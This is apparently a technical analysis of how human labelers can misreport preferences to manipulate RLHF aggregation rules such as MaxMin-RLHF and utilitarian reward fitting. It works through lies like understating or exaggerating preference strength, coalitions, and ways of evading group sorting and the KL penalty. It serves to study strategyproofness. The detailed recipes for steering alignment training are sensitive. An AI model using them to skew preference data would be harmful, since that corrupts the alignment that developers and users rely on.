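A labeler gains under the utilitarian rule by exaggerating the strength of his preferences, but under MaxMin-RLHF he can gain by understating it, because the method optimizes for whichever group seems to be getting the least. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a two-labeler example to prove that the method is not strategyproof. One step of the proof needs correcting, though the conclusion stands. The proof also leaves out three things that affect how well such a lie works: where each reward's zero is set, how the algorithm sorts labelers into groups, and the KL penalty.

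### Sorting labelers and serving the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues' method needs data that show which labeler gave each answer, but the data don't have to show which group each labeler belongs to. The engineers choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each. The algorithm then alternates between two steps in a form of expectation-maximization, a standard way to fit a statistical model when some relevant facts (here, group membership) are hidden.

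In the first step, the algorithm multiplies the BTL probabilities of each labeler's choices under each reward model and assigns him to the group whose model gives the highest product. Suppose he chose the more concise response in 8 pairs out of 10, and that one model gives such a choice a probability of 73% and the other 50%. His choices are about six times as probable under the first model, so he joins that group. The assignment is "hard", meaning that he belongs wholly to one group even if the evidence is close. In the second step, the algorithm refits each reward model to the choices of its group's current members. It repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

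Next comes the training of the policy, which maximizes

min over groups u of E[r_u(s, π(s))] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r_u is the fitted reward of group u, π_ref is the fine-tuned model from the first stage of RLHF, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π_ref. In each round, the algorithm estimates every group's average reward under the current policy, finds the group with the lowest average, and updates the policy toward that group's preferences using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes a policy in small steps. The number of people in a group doesn't appear in the objective.

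Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF in 2024 because a single reward model was failing minorities. They had GPT-4 play two types of labeler, one preferring answers an elementary school student could follow and the other preferring answers only a PhD student in the field could understand. With equal numbers of each, a single reward model predicted the two types' held-out choices with 66.8% and 70.4% accuracy. With a ratio of 10 to 1, accuracy was 71.6% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing. In a separate test with two equal groups, the sorting procedure put every simulated labeler in the right group by the fourth iteration. The simulated labelers all answered according to their instructions, so these experiments show how the method handles sincere disagreement but do not test the incentives it creates.

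### The counterexample

In Kleine Buening and colleagues' example, each labeler has his own reward, and the outputs are again a, with features (1/2, 1/2), and b, with features (3/4, 0). Labeler 1 again has the parameter (1, 0), so he cares only about conciseness. Labeler 2 now has (1/2, 1/2), so he cares equally about conciseness and politeness.

| | Output a | Output b |
|---|---|---|
| True utility of labeler 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
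| True utility of labeler 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Lower of the two, both honest | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Reward of labeler 1 if he reports (1, −1) | 0 | 0.75 |
| Lower of the two after that report | 0 | 0.375 |
| Reward of labeler 1 if he reports (1/2, 0) | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Lower of the two after that report | 0.25 | 0.375 |

With honest reports, the method chooses a. If labeler 1 reports (1, −1), he appears to get nothing from a, so the method chooses b because it now appears to give the worse-off labeler more than a does. Labeler 1's true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

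This argument compares only the two policies that always give the same output. But the formal model also allows random policies, and a language model samples its responses. So let p be the probability of b. After the lie, labeler 1's apparent utility is 0.75p, while labeler 2's is 0.5 − 0.125p. The first rises with p and the second falls, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal:

0.75p = 0.5 − 0.125p, which gives p = 4/7

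At that point both labelers appear to get about 0.429, which is more than the 0.375 that labeler 2 gets if the policy always gives b. The training procedure would find this mixture by itself. Starting from a policy that always gives a, it would move the policy toward b because labeler 1 would be worse off. Once p passed 4/7, labeler 2 would be worse off, and training would move the policy back toward a.

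The lie (1, −1) therefore brings labeler 1 a true utility of about 0.643, not 0.75. He still gains 0.143, so the proposition holds. (With honest reports, allowing random policies changes nothing. Labeler 2 is at least as badly off as labeler 1 under every mixture and does best when p is zero.)

### Why understating works

Labeler 1 can get the full 0.75 with a lie that looks milder. If he reports (1/2, 0), half his true parameter, his apparent utility is 0.25 + 0.125p. Labeler 2's is still 0.5 − 0.125p, and the two are equal only at p = 1. Labeler 1 looks worse off under every other mixture, so the method maximizes his apparent utility by choosing b.

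Labeler 1 manipulates MaxMin-RLHF by understating his preference for b over a, whereas under the utilitarian rule he had to exaggerate it. If he were honest, he would pick b over a 56% of the time. To manipulate the utilitarian rule, he had to pick b more than 62% of the time, but here he picks it only 53% of the time. He gets his favorite output by seeming to care less about it, because halving the parameter also halves the benefit he seems to get from everything else.

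A report (x, y) makes the method choose b outright when x ≤ 1/2 and x > 2y. The first condition keeps his apparent reward for b at or below labeler 2's, and the second keeps b ahead of a in his reported preferences. The report closest to the truth that satisfies both is (1/2, 0). Smaller understatements bring smaller gains. If he reports c times his true parameter, with c between 1/2 and 1, then

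p = (4 − 4c) / (2c + 1)

so understating by a tenth raises the probability of b from zero to 14%. Scaling up gains him nothing here. With c above 1 he looks better off than before, labeler 2 remains the worst off, and the policy keeps choosing a.

The lie also works against larger groups of opponents. Suppose everyone's reported utility under labeler 1's favorite policy is positive, including his own. He can scale down his reported utilities until his is the lowest under that policy. His reported utility under any other policy is lower still, so every other policy has a lower minimum. The method therefore chooses his favorite, however many labelers oppose him, provided it learns a separate reward for him. Under the utilitarian rule, by contrast, each opposing labeler adds to the margin he must overcome.

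If everyone understands this, everyone who isn't already getting his favorite policy has a reason to shrink his report. Labeler 2 can restore a by understating at least as much as labeler 1 does. Labeler 1 can then get b back by going to half of labeler 2's new scale, and so on. The utilitarian rule led to the same kind of race, but toward the maximum length instead of toward zero. Sampling noise limits how far labelers can safely shrink their reports. A labeler who shrinks a reward difference of 1 to 0.5 needs about 64 comparisons for the fitted difference to be two standard errors from zero. If he shrinks it to 0.01, he needs about 160,000. With fewer, his fitted reward may well point the wrong way, and the method will then optimize for preferences he doesn't have.

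A labeler can understate the strength of his preferences only if his picks are partly random, because always picking the output he prefers doesn't reveal how strongly he prefers it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) contains a theorem about this limiting case for standard RLHF with pooled answers. In this case, labelers can misreport only which output they prefer, and the method converges to a strategyproof rule that decides each issue by a separate vote.

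Maximin isn't protected from manipulation in the same way. If labelers choose with perfect consistency, every fitted parameter vector reaches the maximum length, so suppose that all of them have length 1. Honest reports then give b a probability of 49%. If labeler 1 instead reports (0.7, −0.71), which also has length 1, the probability of b rises to 100%. This report lowers his apparent reward for b from 0.75 to about 0.53 by moving weight to a feature that b lacks.

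### Where the zero lies

All of this depends on rewards being positive, since halving a negative reward makes a labeler look better off rather than worse off. Comparisons can't show whether rewards are positive, because they determine only the differences between rewards.

In the linear model, an output whose features are all zero has a reward of zero, so the origin of the feature space sets everyone's zero point. Suppose we subtract 1 from both features of every output, so that a becomes (−1/2, −1/2) and b becomes (−1/4, −1). This lowers each labeler's true reward for every output by 1, which doesn't change his preferences or honest answers, and honest reports still select a. But reporting (1/2, 0) now fails, because it makes labeler 1 look better off than labeler 2 under every policy. If he reports (2.5, 0) instead, his apparent rewards are −1.25 for a and −0.625 for b, and the method chooses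 b. So the shift means he has to exaggerate rather than understate to gain.

Neural reward models may also have a free constant, which depends on the starting values and the optimizer because training on comparisons doesn't determine it. This constant can change the policy even if every labeler is honest. In the original example, lowering labeler 1's reward for every output by 0.375 doesn't affect how well the model predicts his answers, but it makes the method choose b outright.

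*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators who understand the aggregation rule as strategic agents. But a labeler who knows that the system maximizes the minimum still can't tell whether to understate or exaggerate without knowing whether the fitted rewards are positive. This uncertainty accidentally gives some protection against outsiders, though it comes with the risk that an arbitrary constant decides whose preferences count.

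### What normalization changes

The obvious remedy is to put every group's reward on a common scale before taking the minimum. Chakraborty and colleagues don't describe such a step, and their objective uses the fitted rewards unchanged, as does the revised egalitarian rule of Zhong and colleagues.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, argue that normalization is crucial for a maximin objective. They observe that if one group's reward is lower than all the others for every output, the best policy depends largely on that group and neglects the rest. They treat this as a problem of balance between objectives and don't discuss labelers causing it on purpose, which is what an understating labeler tries to do.

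They list two existing remedies. One subtracts each group's lowest reward for the prompt, as Zhong and colleagues' original egalitarian rule did. The other subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) proposes a method outside the maximin family that also standardizes by group, using each preference group's historical mean and standard deviation so that groups with very high or very low success rates don't lose influence over training.

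Wang and colleagues themselves use

P(r) = r − β log E[exp(r/β)]

where the expected value is over responses from the reference model π_ref. Adding a constant to r raises both terms equally, so the constant drops out. Substituting P(r) into the objective shows what the method then does. Each group's score becomes −β times the KL divergence between the chosen policy and the policy that would be best for that group alone. The method therefore looks for a compromise whose largest divergence from any group's favorite policy is as small as possible.

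The following table gives the probability of b in the two-labeler example under each approach. Only the last row includes the KL penalty, with β = 0.1 and a reference model that produces a and b equally often.

| Treatment of rewards | Truth (1, 0) | Report (1/2, 0) | Report (2.5, 0) | Report (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Subtract the lowest reward | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
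| Subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Operator of Wang and colleagues | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Subtracting the lowest reward makes the lie (1, −1) backfire, but labeler 1 still gains by understating his preference for b. His apparent benefit from b is now the difference between his reported rewards for b and a, and the smaller that difference, the more often the method must choose b to bring him level with labeler 2. Under the operator of Wang and colleagues, understating hurts him and exaggerating helps him, because reporting a more extreme favorite policy moves the compromise toward that policy.

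Standardizing looks safe in the table only because, with two outputs, it discards everything except which one each labeler prefers. Suppose we add the empty reply c, with features (0, 0), and compute each labeler's mean and standard deviation over the three outputs with equal weight. Honest reports then give b a probability of 51%. If labeler 1 instead reports (−0.2, −1), he claims to like the empty reply best, b (his real favorite) slightly less, and a by far the least. His standardized rewards for a, b and c are then −1.37, 0.39 and 0.98. Labeler 2's are the mirror image, 0.98, 0.39 and −1.37. Choosing b every time is the only policy that gives both labelers 0.39, so maximin picks b as the compromise between a and c.

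So normalization solves the problem of arbitrary constants, but labelers can still gain by lying, although the best lie is different. The calculations cover only one small example, and another normalization might do better.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents a related method that doesn't use reward levels. It trains the policy directly on comparisons, without separate reward models, using groups known in advance. The method minimizes the prediction error for the group whose choices the policy predicts worst. Adding a constant to all of a group's rewards doesn't change this error, because it depends only on differences between responses.

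Suppose two groups compare the same two outputs, a and b, and the policy can't treat the groups differently. Minimizing the larger error then sets the policy's implied preference for b to the median of 50% and the two groups' rates of picking b. If the groups lean in opposite directions, the result is 50%, however strongly either claims to feel. If both lean toward b, say at 56% and 60%, the result is 56%, and the first group can raise it to 60% by exaggerating. This leaves much less room to manipulate the result than MaxMin-RLHF does, at least for a single pair.

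With many different pairs, a group that answers at random may also distort the result. The algorithm gives more weight to groups with a higher cumulative error, and no policy can bring this group's error below 0.69 per comparison (the natural logarithm of 2). The group could therefore keep a large weight indefinitely, although its answers contain nothing to learn. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-case objective may be too conservative and lower average performance, and they explore a compromise with the ordinary objective.

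### Lying inside a group

The counterexample gives each labeler his own reward. In MaxMin-RLHF itself, a labeler usually shares a reward with others, so his lie has to change the whole group's reward. Chakraborty and colleagues didn't test this with dishonest labelers, but we can roughly estimate the effect from the algorithm's steps.

Suppose two groups of 30 people each have the same true parameters as labelers 1 and 2, and they compare pairs of responses that differ only in that one is more concise by one unit. Honest members of group 1 pick the concise response 73% of the time. If one member always picks the less concise one, the group's rate falls to 71%, and its fitted weight on conciseness falls from 1 to 0.88. This would raise the probability of b from zero to 17%, a small gain for the liar and for the group's 29 honest members.

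But the sorting step would probably move him to group 2 first. That group puts less weight on conciseness, so its reward model gives each of his picks a probability of 38%, compared with 27% under his own group's model. Once he is there, his answers lower the group's weight on conciseness further and strengthen its preference for a. To stay in group 1, judging by these pairs alone, he has to pick the concise response at least 68% of the time. Group 1's weight on conciseness then falls only to 0.99, and b gets a probability of about 1%.

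Hard assignment thus limits a lone liar in a large group, though that is not its purpose. A coalition can get around it. If all 30 members of group 1 understate by half, they move the group's reward as easily as labeler 1 moved his own. A careful individual might also answer like a typical member of a group on most pairs and lie only on the few that matter to him, which may fall outside the formal definition of misreporting.

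A labeler who gets a group to himself can manipulate the result as fully as in the counterexample, since a group of one counts as much as a group of a thousand. Whether he can get one depends largely on how many groups the engineers allow. If they allow two and there are two real clusters of opinion, the algorithm would have to merge the clusters to give him his own group, which would fit the data much worse. If they allow three, it may well give the third to the most unusual labeler.

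Mild lies are less likely than large ones to get a labeler his own group. Over 100 of the pairs above, a labeler who understates by half typically gives answers about 16 times as probable under his pretended parameter as under his group's, but about one honest labeler in 55 would stand out as much by chance. He might need a more conspicuous lie to get his own group than to steer the policy once he had it.

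Other rules take a group's size into account. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes one that limits what a misreporting group can achieve according to its share of the population. A group with share w can't raise the probability of its favorite output above (1 + w)/2, so a group with a tenth of the population can reach at most 55%. Maximin has no such cap, and labeler 1 can reach 100% against any number of opponents. Maximin ignores group size by design, to protect an honest minority from being outvoted.

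### How far the KL penalty holds the policy back

The proof by Kleine Buening and colleagues leaves out the KL penalty, but in the example a labeler can still gain by lying when the penalty is included. If the reference model gives a and b equal probability, then for any finite β the trained model's probability of b is below one half when the labeler reports truthfully and equally far above one half when the labeler reports (1/2, 0). The size of the gain and the choice of lie both depend heavily on the penalty.

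| Strength of the penalty | Truth (1, 0) | Report (1/2, 0) | Report (1, −1) | Report (1/2, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.57 | 1 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.57 | above 0.99 |
| β = 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

The entries are again probabilities of b. As the penalty grows, understating by half loses most of its effect. The small reward difference that makes labeler 1 appear worst off also means that the policy earns little reward for moving away from the reference model. His gain in true utility falls from 0.25 without the penalty to 0.14 at β = 0.1 and 0.016 at β = 1.

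The report (1/2, −2) avoids this problem. It keeps his apparent reward for b at 0.375, so he still looks no better off than labeler 2, but lowers his apparent reward for a to −0.75. He now seems both badly off and strongly in favor of b, and even at β = 1 he gets b three times out of four. So when there is a penalty, a labeler should understate how well off he is and exaggerate how much the choice matters to him. The length limit B restricts how much he can exaggerate. This report requires a B of at least 2.06, about twice the length of his true parameter.

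The penalty protects better when the reference model rarely produces the output that the labeler wants. If the reference model produces b only 1% of the time, the same lie raises that to 3% at β = 1, but to 99.9% at β = 0.1. The lie multiplies the reference model's odds of producing b, so a labeler who can claim a reward difference much larger than β can make b likely even if the reference model very rarely produces it.

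## How much damage one misreporting labeler can do

In the two-output example for pessimistic social welfare, labeler 1's lie eliminated a quarter of the attainable welfare. A method could be vulnerable to such lies and still learn a nearly optimal policy, so Kleine Buening and colleagues also examined how bad the result can get. Their Proposition 3.4 describes a case in which one lie destroys almost all of the labelers' combined utility.

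The proposition covers only pessimistic social welfare. Its proof sums utilities that the paper averages elsewhere, which matters a lot when there are many labelers. The paper has no counterpart for MaxMin-RLHF, but one is easy to build. Adding labelers doesn't reduce the damage there.

### A large loss for a tiny gain

The construction has three features, which we can call accuracy, politeness and alliteration. Labeler 1 has the parameter (0, 1, 0) and cares only about politeness. Each of the other k − 1 labelers has (B/(k − 1), 0, 0), so they care only about accuracy and their weights add up to B. Nobody cares about alliteration. There are two outputs:

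φ(a) = (√(L² − 2ε²), 0, 0)

φ(b) = (0, ε, √(L² − ε²))

Here ε is a small positive number. Output a is accurate and has no other qualities, while b is very alliterative, slightly polite and not accurate at all. The table gives the numbers for 11 labelers, B = L = 1 and ε = 0.01.

| | Output a | Output b |
|---|---|---|
| True utility of labeler 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| True utility of each of the other ten | 0.09999 | 0 |
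| True total | 0.9999 | 0.01 |
| Reward of labeler 1 if he reports (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.99995 |
| Total after that report | 0.9999 | 0.99995 |

If everyone is honest, the method chooses a. If labeler 1 pretends to care only about alliteration, as strongly as the length limit allows, the method chooses b. He gains 0.01 and the others lose a combined 0.9999. The true total falls from about 1 to 0.01, and a smaller ε would bring it closer to zero.

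In the earlier example, labeler 1 had to make a true lead of 0.25 look larger than 0.5. Here he exaggerates a true lead of 0.01 a hundredfold, to 1. He picks b over a 73% of the time, whereas he would pick it 50.25% of the time if he were honest. The ten honest labelers pick a 52.5% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

### Total or average welfare

The lower bound on suboptimality in Proposition 3.4 is BL − 3ε, which is 0.97 with these numbers. This bound holds for the sum of the labelers' utilities, which falls by 0.99. But the March 2025 preprint by Kleine Buening and colleagues defines social welfare as the average of those utilities. The average falls from 0.091 to 0.0009, so the suboptimality is only 0.09. Under that definition, the stated bound is too large by roughly a factor of k.

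Kleine Buening and colleagues write in the abstract in the NeurIPS 2025 proceedings that one strategic labeler can cause "arbitrarily large misalignment with social welfare", but they don't specify a measure of misalignment there.

The proof's further conclusion that the suboptimality "can be maximal" is too strong, whether welfare is measured as total or average utility. Eleven labelers whose rewards can reach 1 could have a total utility of 11 or an average of 1, and the lie reduces either by about one eleventh.

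It's possible to work out how much one labeler can cost the others in general. Assume that the method estimates every reported parameter exactly. Let S be the sum of the honest labelers' parameters, θ₁ the liar's true parameter and θ₁′ the one he reports. Let z* be the average feature vector of the best policy, and ẑ that of the policy the method chooses after the lie. The method chose the second policy because it looked at least as good on the reports:

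⟨S + θ₁′, ẑ⟩ ≥ ⟨S + θ₁′, z*⟩

Rearranging gives

⟨S, z* − ẑ⟩ ≤ ⟨θ₁′, ẑ − z*⟩ ≤ 2BL

The left side is the honest labelers' combined loss. The last step holds because no labeler can claim a difference of more than 2BL between two policies. The liar's own loss, measured with his true parameter, is also at most 2BL. The total loss is therefore at most 4BL, and **the average loss is at most 4BL/k**.

The bound of 4BL/k on the loss covers even a labeler who lowers his own utility by misreporting. A saboteur who shares the others' preferences but reports the exact opposite can cause a loss close to this bound. A strategic labeler misreports only if he gains, so his own utility doesn't add to the loss and the bound drops to 2BL/k. With B = L = 1, 2BL/k is 0.18 for 11 labelers and 0.002 for 1,000.

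A strategic labeler can also come close to his bound, doing about twice as much damage as in the published construction. Suppose the only features are accuracy and politeness, and both can be negative. Output a has features (1, 0) and output b has (−0.99995, 0.01), so b is very inaccurate and slightly polite. Ten honest labelers each put a weight of 0.099 on accuracy, and labeler 1 again cares only about politeness. If he reports (−1, 0), pretending to like inaccuracy, the method chooses b. The true total falls from 0.99 to −0.98, and he gains 0.01 as before.

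If m labelers lie together and gain as a group, the same derivation gives an average loss of at most 2mBL/k. This bound depends on the share of labelers who lie, so it is the same for ten liars among a thousand as for one among a hundred.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* contains a related result for standard RLHF with pooled answers. If every labeler is decisive, the trained system's overall effect is close to a weighted average of the effects of training on each labeler alone, so a labeler with a hundredth of the weight contributes only a hundredth of that average.

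### When the ratio can collapse

The approximation ratio is 0.01 in the published example, and it is the same for totals and averages. It can go to zero with any number of labelers, even though the average loss shrinks as labelers are added.

But it can only do so if the best policy is worth very little to the average labeler. Write W* for the best policy's average welfare. When a strategic labeler lies, the ratio is at least

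1 − 2BL/(kW*)

With B = L = 1, a thousand labelers and a W* of 0.5, no single strategic labeler can push the ratio below 0.996. In the published construction, W* is about BL/k, so it shrinks as fast as the bound on the loss as the number of labelers, k, grows. With a thousand labelers, the best policy would give the average labeler a utility of 0.001, and one labeler's misreporting would eliminate nearly all of it.

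Individuals can lose a lot even when the average loss is small. Suppose there are 12 labelers and two outputs, a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1). Six labelers have the parameter (0.9, 0), five have (0, 0.9), and the liar has (0, 0.05). Output a has the higher true total, 5.4 against 4.55. If the liar reports (0, 1), the apparent total for b rises to 5.5 and the method chooses b. Six people then drop from 0.9 to zero, but five others gain 0.9 each, so average welfare falls by only 0.07, and the ratio of b's true total to a's is 0.84.

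The bound also guarantees little when k is small. If the parties are stakeholder groups, a developer might consult only three of them. The average group could then lose up to two thirds of BL if one group misreports, although the misreporting group's members would have to agree on the lie.

### What the lie needs

The honest labelers in the proof have very weak preferences, and the lie depends on that. Suppose they all cared about accuracy at full strength, with parameters (1, 0, 0). With two labelers in all, the lie would still narrowly succeed, because the honest labeler would give a reward of 0.9999 to a and the liar would give 0.99995 to b. With three labelers, the total for a would be nearly 2 and the lie would fail. With 11, the total for a would be nearly 10.

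So the liar again needs the other labelers' net lead to be small, either because they barely care, as in the proof, or because their preferences mostly cancel out, as in the example with 12 labelers.

The lie also works only if the estimates are very precise, because b then leads a by only about Bε²/(2L), or 0.00005 with the numbers above. This lead shrinks with the square of ε, so a smaller ε makes the construction more sensitive to estimation error. That contradicts the proof's claim that estimation error would have no effect because ε doesn't depend on the reward parameters and can be arbitrarily small.

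Suppose each of the 11 labelers compares a with b directly n times. The fitted lead of b over a, summed over all labelers, has a standard error of about 6.7/√n. With 10,000 comparisons each, that is 0.067, more than a thousand times the lead the lie produces, so the choice between the two outputs would be close to a coin toss. The liar would still gain, since honest answers would almost certainly have produced a, but his expected gain would be 0.005 rather than 0.01. The expected total would fall to about 0.5 rather than to 0.01.

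Pessimism can also reverse such a small lead. The feature vector of b is slightly longer than that of a, so b gets a slightly larger uncertainty penalty. If coverage is equal in all directions and the confidence sets have a radius of 0.1, that difference is enough to keep a ahead.

These problems mostly disappear if the honest labelers care slightly less than the proof assumes. Everything else in the next table is the same, including the lie. The last column shows how many comparisons each labeler must make to put b's lead two standard errors above zero, at which point the lie works about 98% of the time.

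| Each honest labeler's weight on accuracy | True total lost | Lead of b after the lie | Comparisons needed per labeler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.00005 | 72 billion |
| 0.099 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 1.8 million |
| 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 18,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 720 |

Weakening the honest preferences by a tenth reduces the damage by only about a tenth, but it reduces the data required by a factor of about four million. So the conclusion of Proposition 3.4 doesn't require implausibly exact estimates, though the version in the proof does.

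The liar can also widen the lead by reporting (−0.707, 0, 0.707) instead of (0, 0, 1). Both reports use his whole length limit, but in the new one he claims to dislike accuracy as well as to like alliteration. With the original weights of 0.1, the apparent total is then 0.29 for a and 0.71 for b. The lead of 0.41 is more than 8,000 times as large as in the proof, and about 1,100 comparisons per labeler are enough. He now has to pick b over a in 80% of their comparisons.

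This stronger lie also works when the honest labelers put more weight on accuracy. The liar's report alone gives b an apparent lead of 1.41, so the honest labelers' weights can add up to almost 1.41 instead of 1. If each of them puts 0.13 on accuracy, the lie still succeeds and lowers the true total by 1.29.

The third thing the proof relies on is alliteration, a feature nobody cares about, which makes b look valuable even though b is worth almost nothing to anyone. A liar doesn't need such a feature, as the example with negative features showed. Even if we delete alliteration from the original construction, leaving b with only its 0.01 of politeness, labeler 1 can get b chosen by pretending to dislike accuracy. His lead is then as small as in the proof, and slightly weaker honest preferences widen it in the same way.

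Joint fitting with two shared dimensions doesn't help either, because the reports need two dimensions whether the labeler is honest (accuracy and politeness) or tells the lie used in the proof (accuracy and alliteration).

### The worst case under maximin

Suppose MaxMin-RLHF uses a separate reward for each labeler and no KL penalty. There are two outputs, with feature vectors a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), so a labeler's parameter lists his rewards for a and b. Labeler 1 has (0.9, 1), so he likes both outputs and slightly prefers b. Every other labeler has (1, 0.01) and gets almost nothing from b.

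Suppose the labelers also compare both outputs with an empty reply, to fix the level of each labeler's rewards. The empty reply has zero features, and the trained system isn't allowed to give it.

| | Output a | Output b |
|---|---|---|
| True utility of labeler 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| True utility of each other labeler | 1 | 0.01 |
| Lowest true utility | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Reward of labeler 1 if he reports (0, 0.01) | 0 | 0.01 |
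| Lowest reward after that report | 0 | 0.01 |

Let p be the probability of b. With honest reports, labeler 1 gets 0.9 + 0.1p and everyone else gets 1 − 0.99p. The minimum of the two is largest when they are equal, at p = 0.092, where everyone gets about 0.91.

If labeler 1 reports (0, 0.01), his apparent utility is 0.01p. No other labeler's utility falls below 0.01, so he looks worst off, or tied for worst off, under every policy. The method therefore maximizes his apparent utility by always choosing b. This raises his true utility from 0.91 to 1 and lowers everyone else's to 0.01. The true minimum, which the method is supposed to maximize, also falls to 0.01.

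With a thousand other labelers instead of ten, the method chooses the same policy and the true minimum falls by the same amount, because this calculation doesn't depend on the number of other labelers. The average gets worse as labelers are added, because only the liar benefits. It falls from 0.91 to 0.10 with 11 labelers and to 0.011 with 1,001.

All of this depends on the method learning a separate reward for labeler 1, or giving him a group of his own.

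Like the lie in Proposition 3.4, the lie (0, 0.01) requires precise estimates. It puts b only 0.01 above a in the labeler's fitted reward, a difference that took about 160,000 comparisons to detect in the previous section. But he can again choose a lie that tolerates more estimation error. If he reports (−1, −0.5), he seems to dislike both outputs, a more than b. He looks worst off by a wide margin, and the method still chooses b every time. With 11 labelers, a few hundred comparisons of each pair are enough for this lie to work.

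This more robust lie would backfire if the system could give the empty reply. Labeler 1 would appear to get 0 from the empty reply and −0.5 from b, so the method would choose the empty reply and he would get nothing. The report (0, 0.01) avoids this risk if the estimates are exact, because its reward for b is slightly positive.

### The two rules side by side

The table below compares the construction from Proposition 3.4 with the maximin example, using the lie (0, 0.01). It measures harm by each rule's objective, which is average utility for pessimistic social welfare and the lowest utility for MaxMin-RLHF.

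| | Pessimistic social welfare | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Useful lie | Claim to care strongly about something irrelevant | Claim to get almost nothing from either output |
| Loss with 11 labelers | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Loss with 1,001 labelers | 0.001 | 0.90 |
| Objective after the lie, as a share of its honest value | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| Effect of adding labelers | Loss shrinks in proportion to 1/k | None, if the liar keeps a separate reward |

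The losses in the two examples are on slightly different scales. B is 1 in the pessimistic social welfare example, but it must be at least 1.35 in the maximin example because labeler 1's true parameter has that length. Dividing every reward in the maximin example by 1.35 puts the losses on the same scale, and the minimum then falls from 0.68 to 0.007. This loss is still more than seven times as large as the loss under pessimistic social welfare with 11 labelers, and several hundred times as large as the loss with 1,001.

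The two rules look equally vulnerable by these ratios only because of where zero falls on the reward scale. Adding 1 to every labeler's reward for every output changes neither rule's choice. But with 11 labelers, it raises the ratio for pessimistic social welfare from 0.01 to 0.92, and with 1,001 labelers, to 0.999. It raises the ratio for maximin only to 0.53, however many labelers there are.

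## Whether a real labeler could do this

The labelers in the proofs know the aggregation rule, know what everyone else will report, and answer every comparison exactly as someone with a made-up set of preferences would. Few real labelers could do all of that, but the simplest lies require much less, and some look the same as careless answers. Labelers may be more likely to lack a reason to lie than the ability, especially in ordinary RLHF, where each labeler provides only a small share of the pooled answers.

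### What the labeler has to know

Under the utilitarian rule, a labeler can exaggerate safely without knowing anything about the others. Let S be the sum of the parameters that the other labelers report, and let θ be his true parameter. If he reports cθ, the method picks a policy with average features z. If he reports a larger multiple, c′θ, it picks one with average features z′. Each policy has the highest total under the report that produced it, so

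⟨S + cθ, z⟩ ≥ ⟨S + cθ, z′⟩

⟨S + c′θ, z′⟩ ≥ ⟨S + c′θ, z⟩

Adding the two lines cancels every term with S and leaves

(c′ − c)(⟨θ, z′⟩ − ⟨θ, z⟩) ≥ 0

His true utility under z′ is therefore at least as high as under z, whatever the others report. Exaggerating everything in proportion may not help him, but it can't hurt him if the estimates are exact. This also holds with pessimism if the penalty for uncertainty depends only on the policy and on which outputs the labelers compared.

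Under maximin, understating is similarly safe for a labeler whose rewards are all positive: ties and sampling noise aside, shrinking his reported rewards can't leave him worse off. He needs to know that his rewards are positive, but he doesn't need to know what the other labelers want.

Lies that change the direction of the parameter are riskier than proportional exaggeration. We can see this by adding a long-winded, rude output c = (0.2, −1) to the two-labeler example for the utilitarian rule, which has outputs a = (1/2, 1/2) and b = (3/4, 0). Labeler 1 cares only about conciseness. If he pretends to hate politeness and reports (1, −3), the method chooses c, and he gets 0.2 instead of the 0.5 he would get by reporting honestly. The proportional exaggeration (2.5, 0) still gets him b. To lie about politeness effectively, he has to know which outputs the method might choose.

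He also has to know which rule the developer uses, because the useful lies under the two rules are opposites. Suppose labeler 2 in the same example wrongly believes the rule is maximin and shrinks his report to less than half its true length. The utilitarian rule then chooses b, and his utility falls from 0.5 to zero.

### How many answers it takes, and how much acting

Leaving pessimism aside, suppose labelers 1 and 2 in the original two-output example for the utilitarian rule each compare a with b 100 times. Both fitted rewards are noisy, so the rule selects b about one time in five even when the labelers answer honestly. The table shows what labeler 1 gains by picking b more often.

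| How often labeler 1 picks b | Apparent lead of b | Chance that the method chooses b | His expected true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56%, the honest rate | 0.25 | 19% | 0.55 |
| 65% | 0.63 | 66% | 0.67 |
| 73% | 1 | 95% | 0.74 |
| 88% | 2 | above 99% | 0.75 |

A hundred relevant comparisons are plenty, provided the length limit allows the larger leads. Labeler 1 can also be imprecise. If he aims for 88% but clicks at random on a fifth of the pairs, he ends up at 80%, which gives an apparent lead of 1.4. He needs only a lead above 0.5 to beat an honest labeler 2. If labeler 2 is careless and clicks at random on a third of the pairs, labeler 2's apparent preference for a falls from 0.5 to 0.33, so labeler 1 only has to fake a lead above 0.33.

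A labeler can exaggerate his preferences in proportion without acting, but changing their direction takes more work. To report (1, −1), labeler 1 has to pick the less polite of two equally concise responses 73% of the time, and do so consistently across prompts where politeness takes many forms. He doesn't need to know the thousands of features inside the reward model, because he can imagine a person who dislikes politeness and answer as that person would. He could also have a language model answer for him, much as Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate their labelers.

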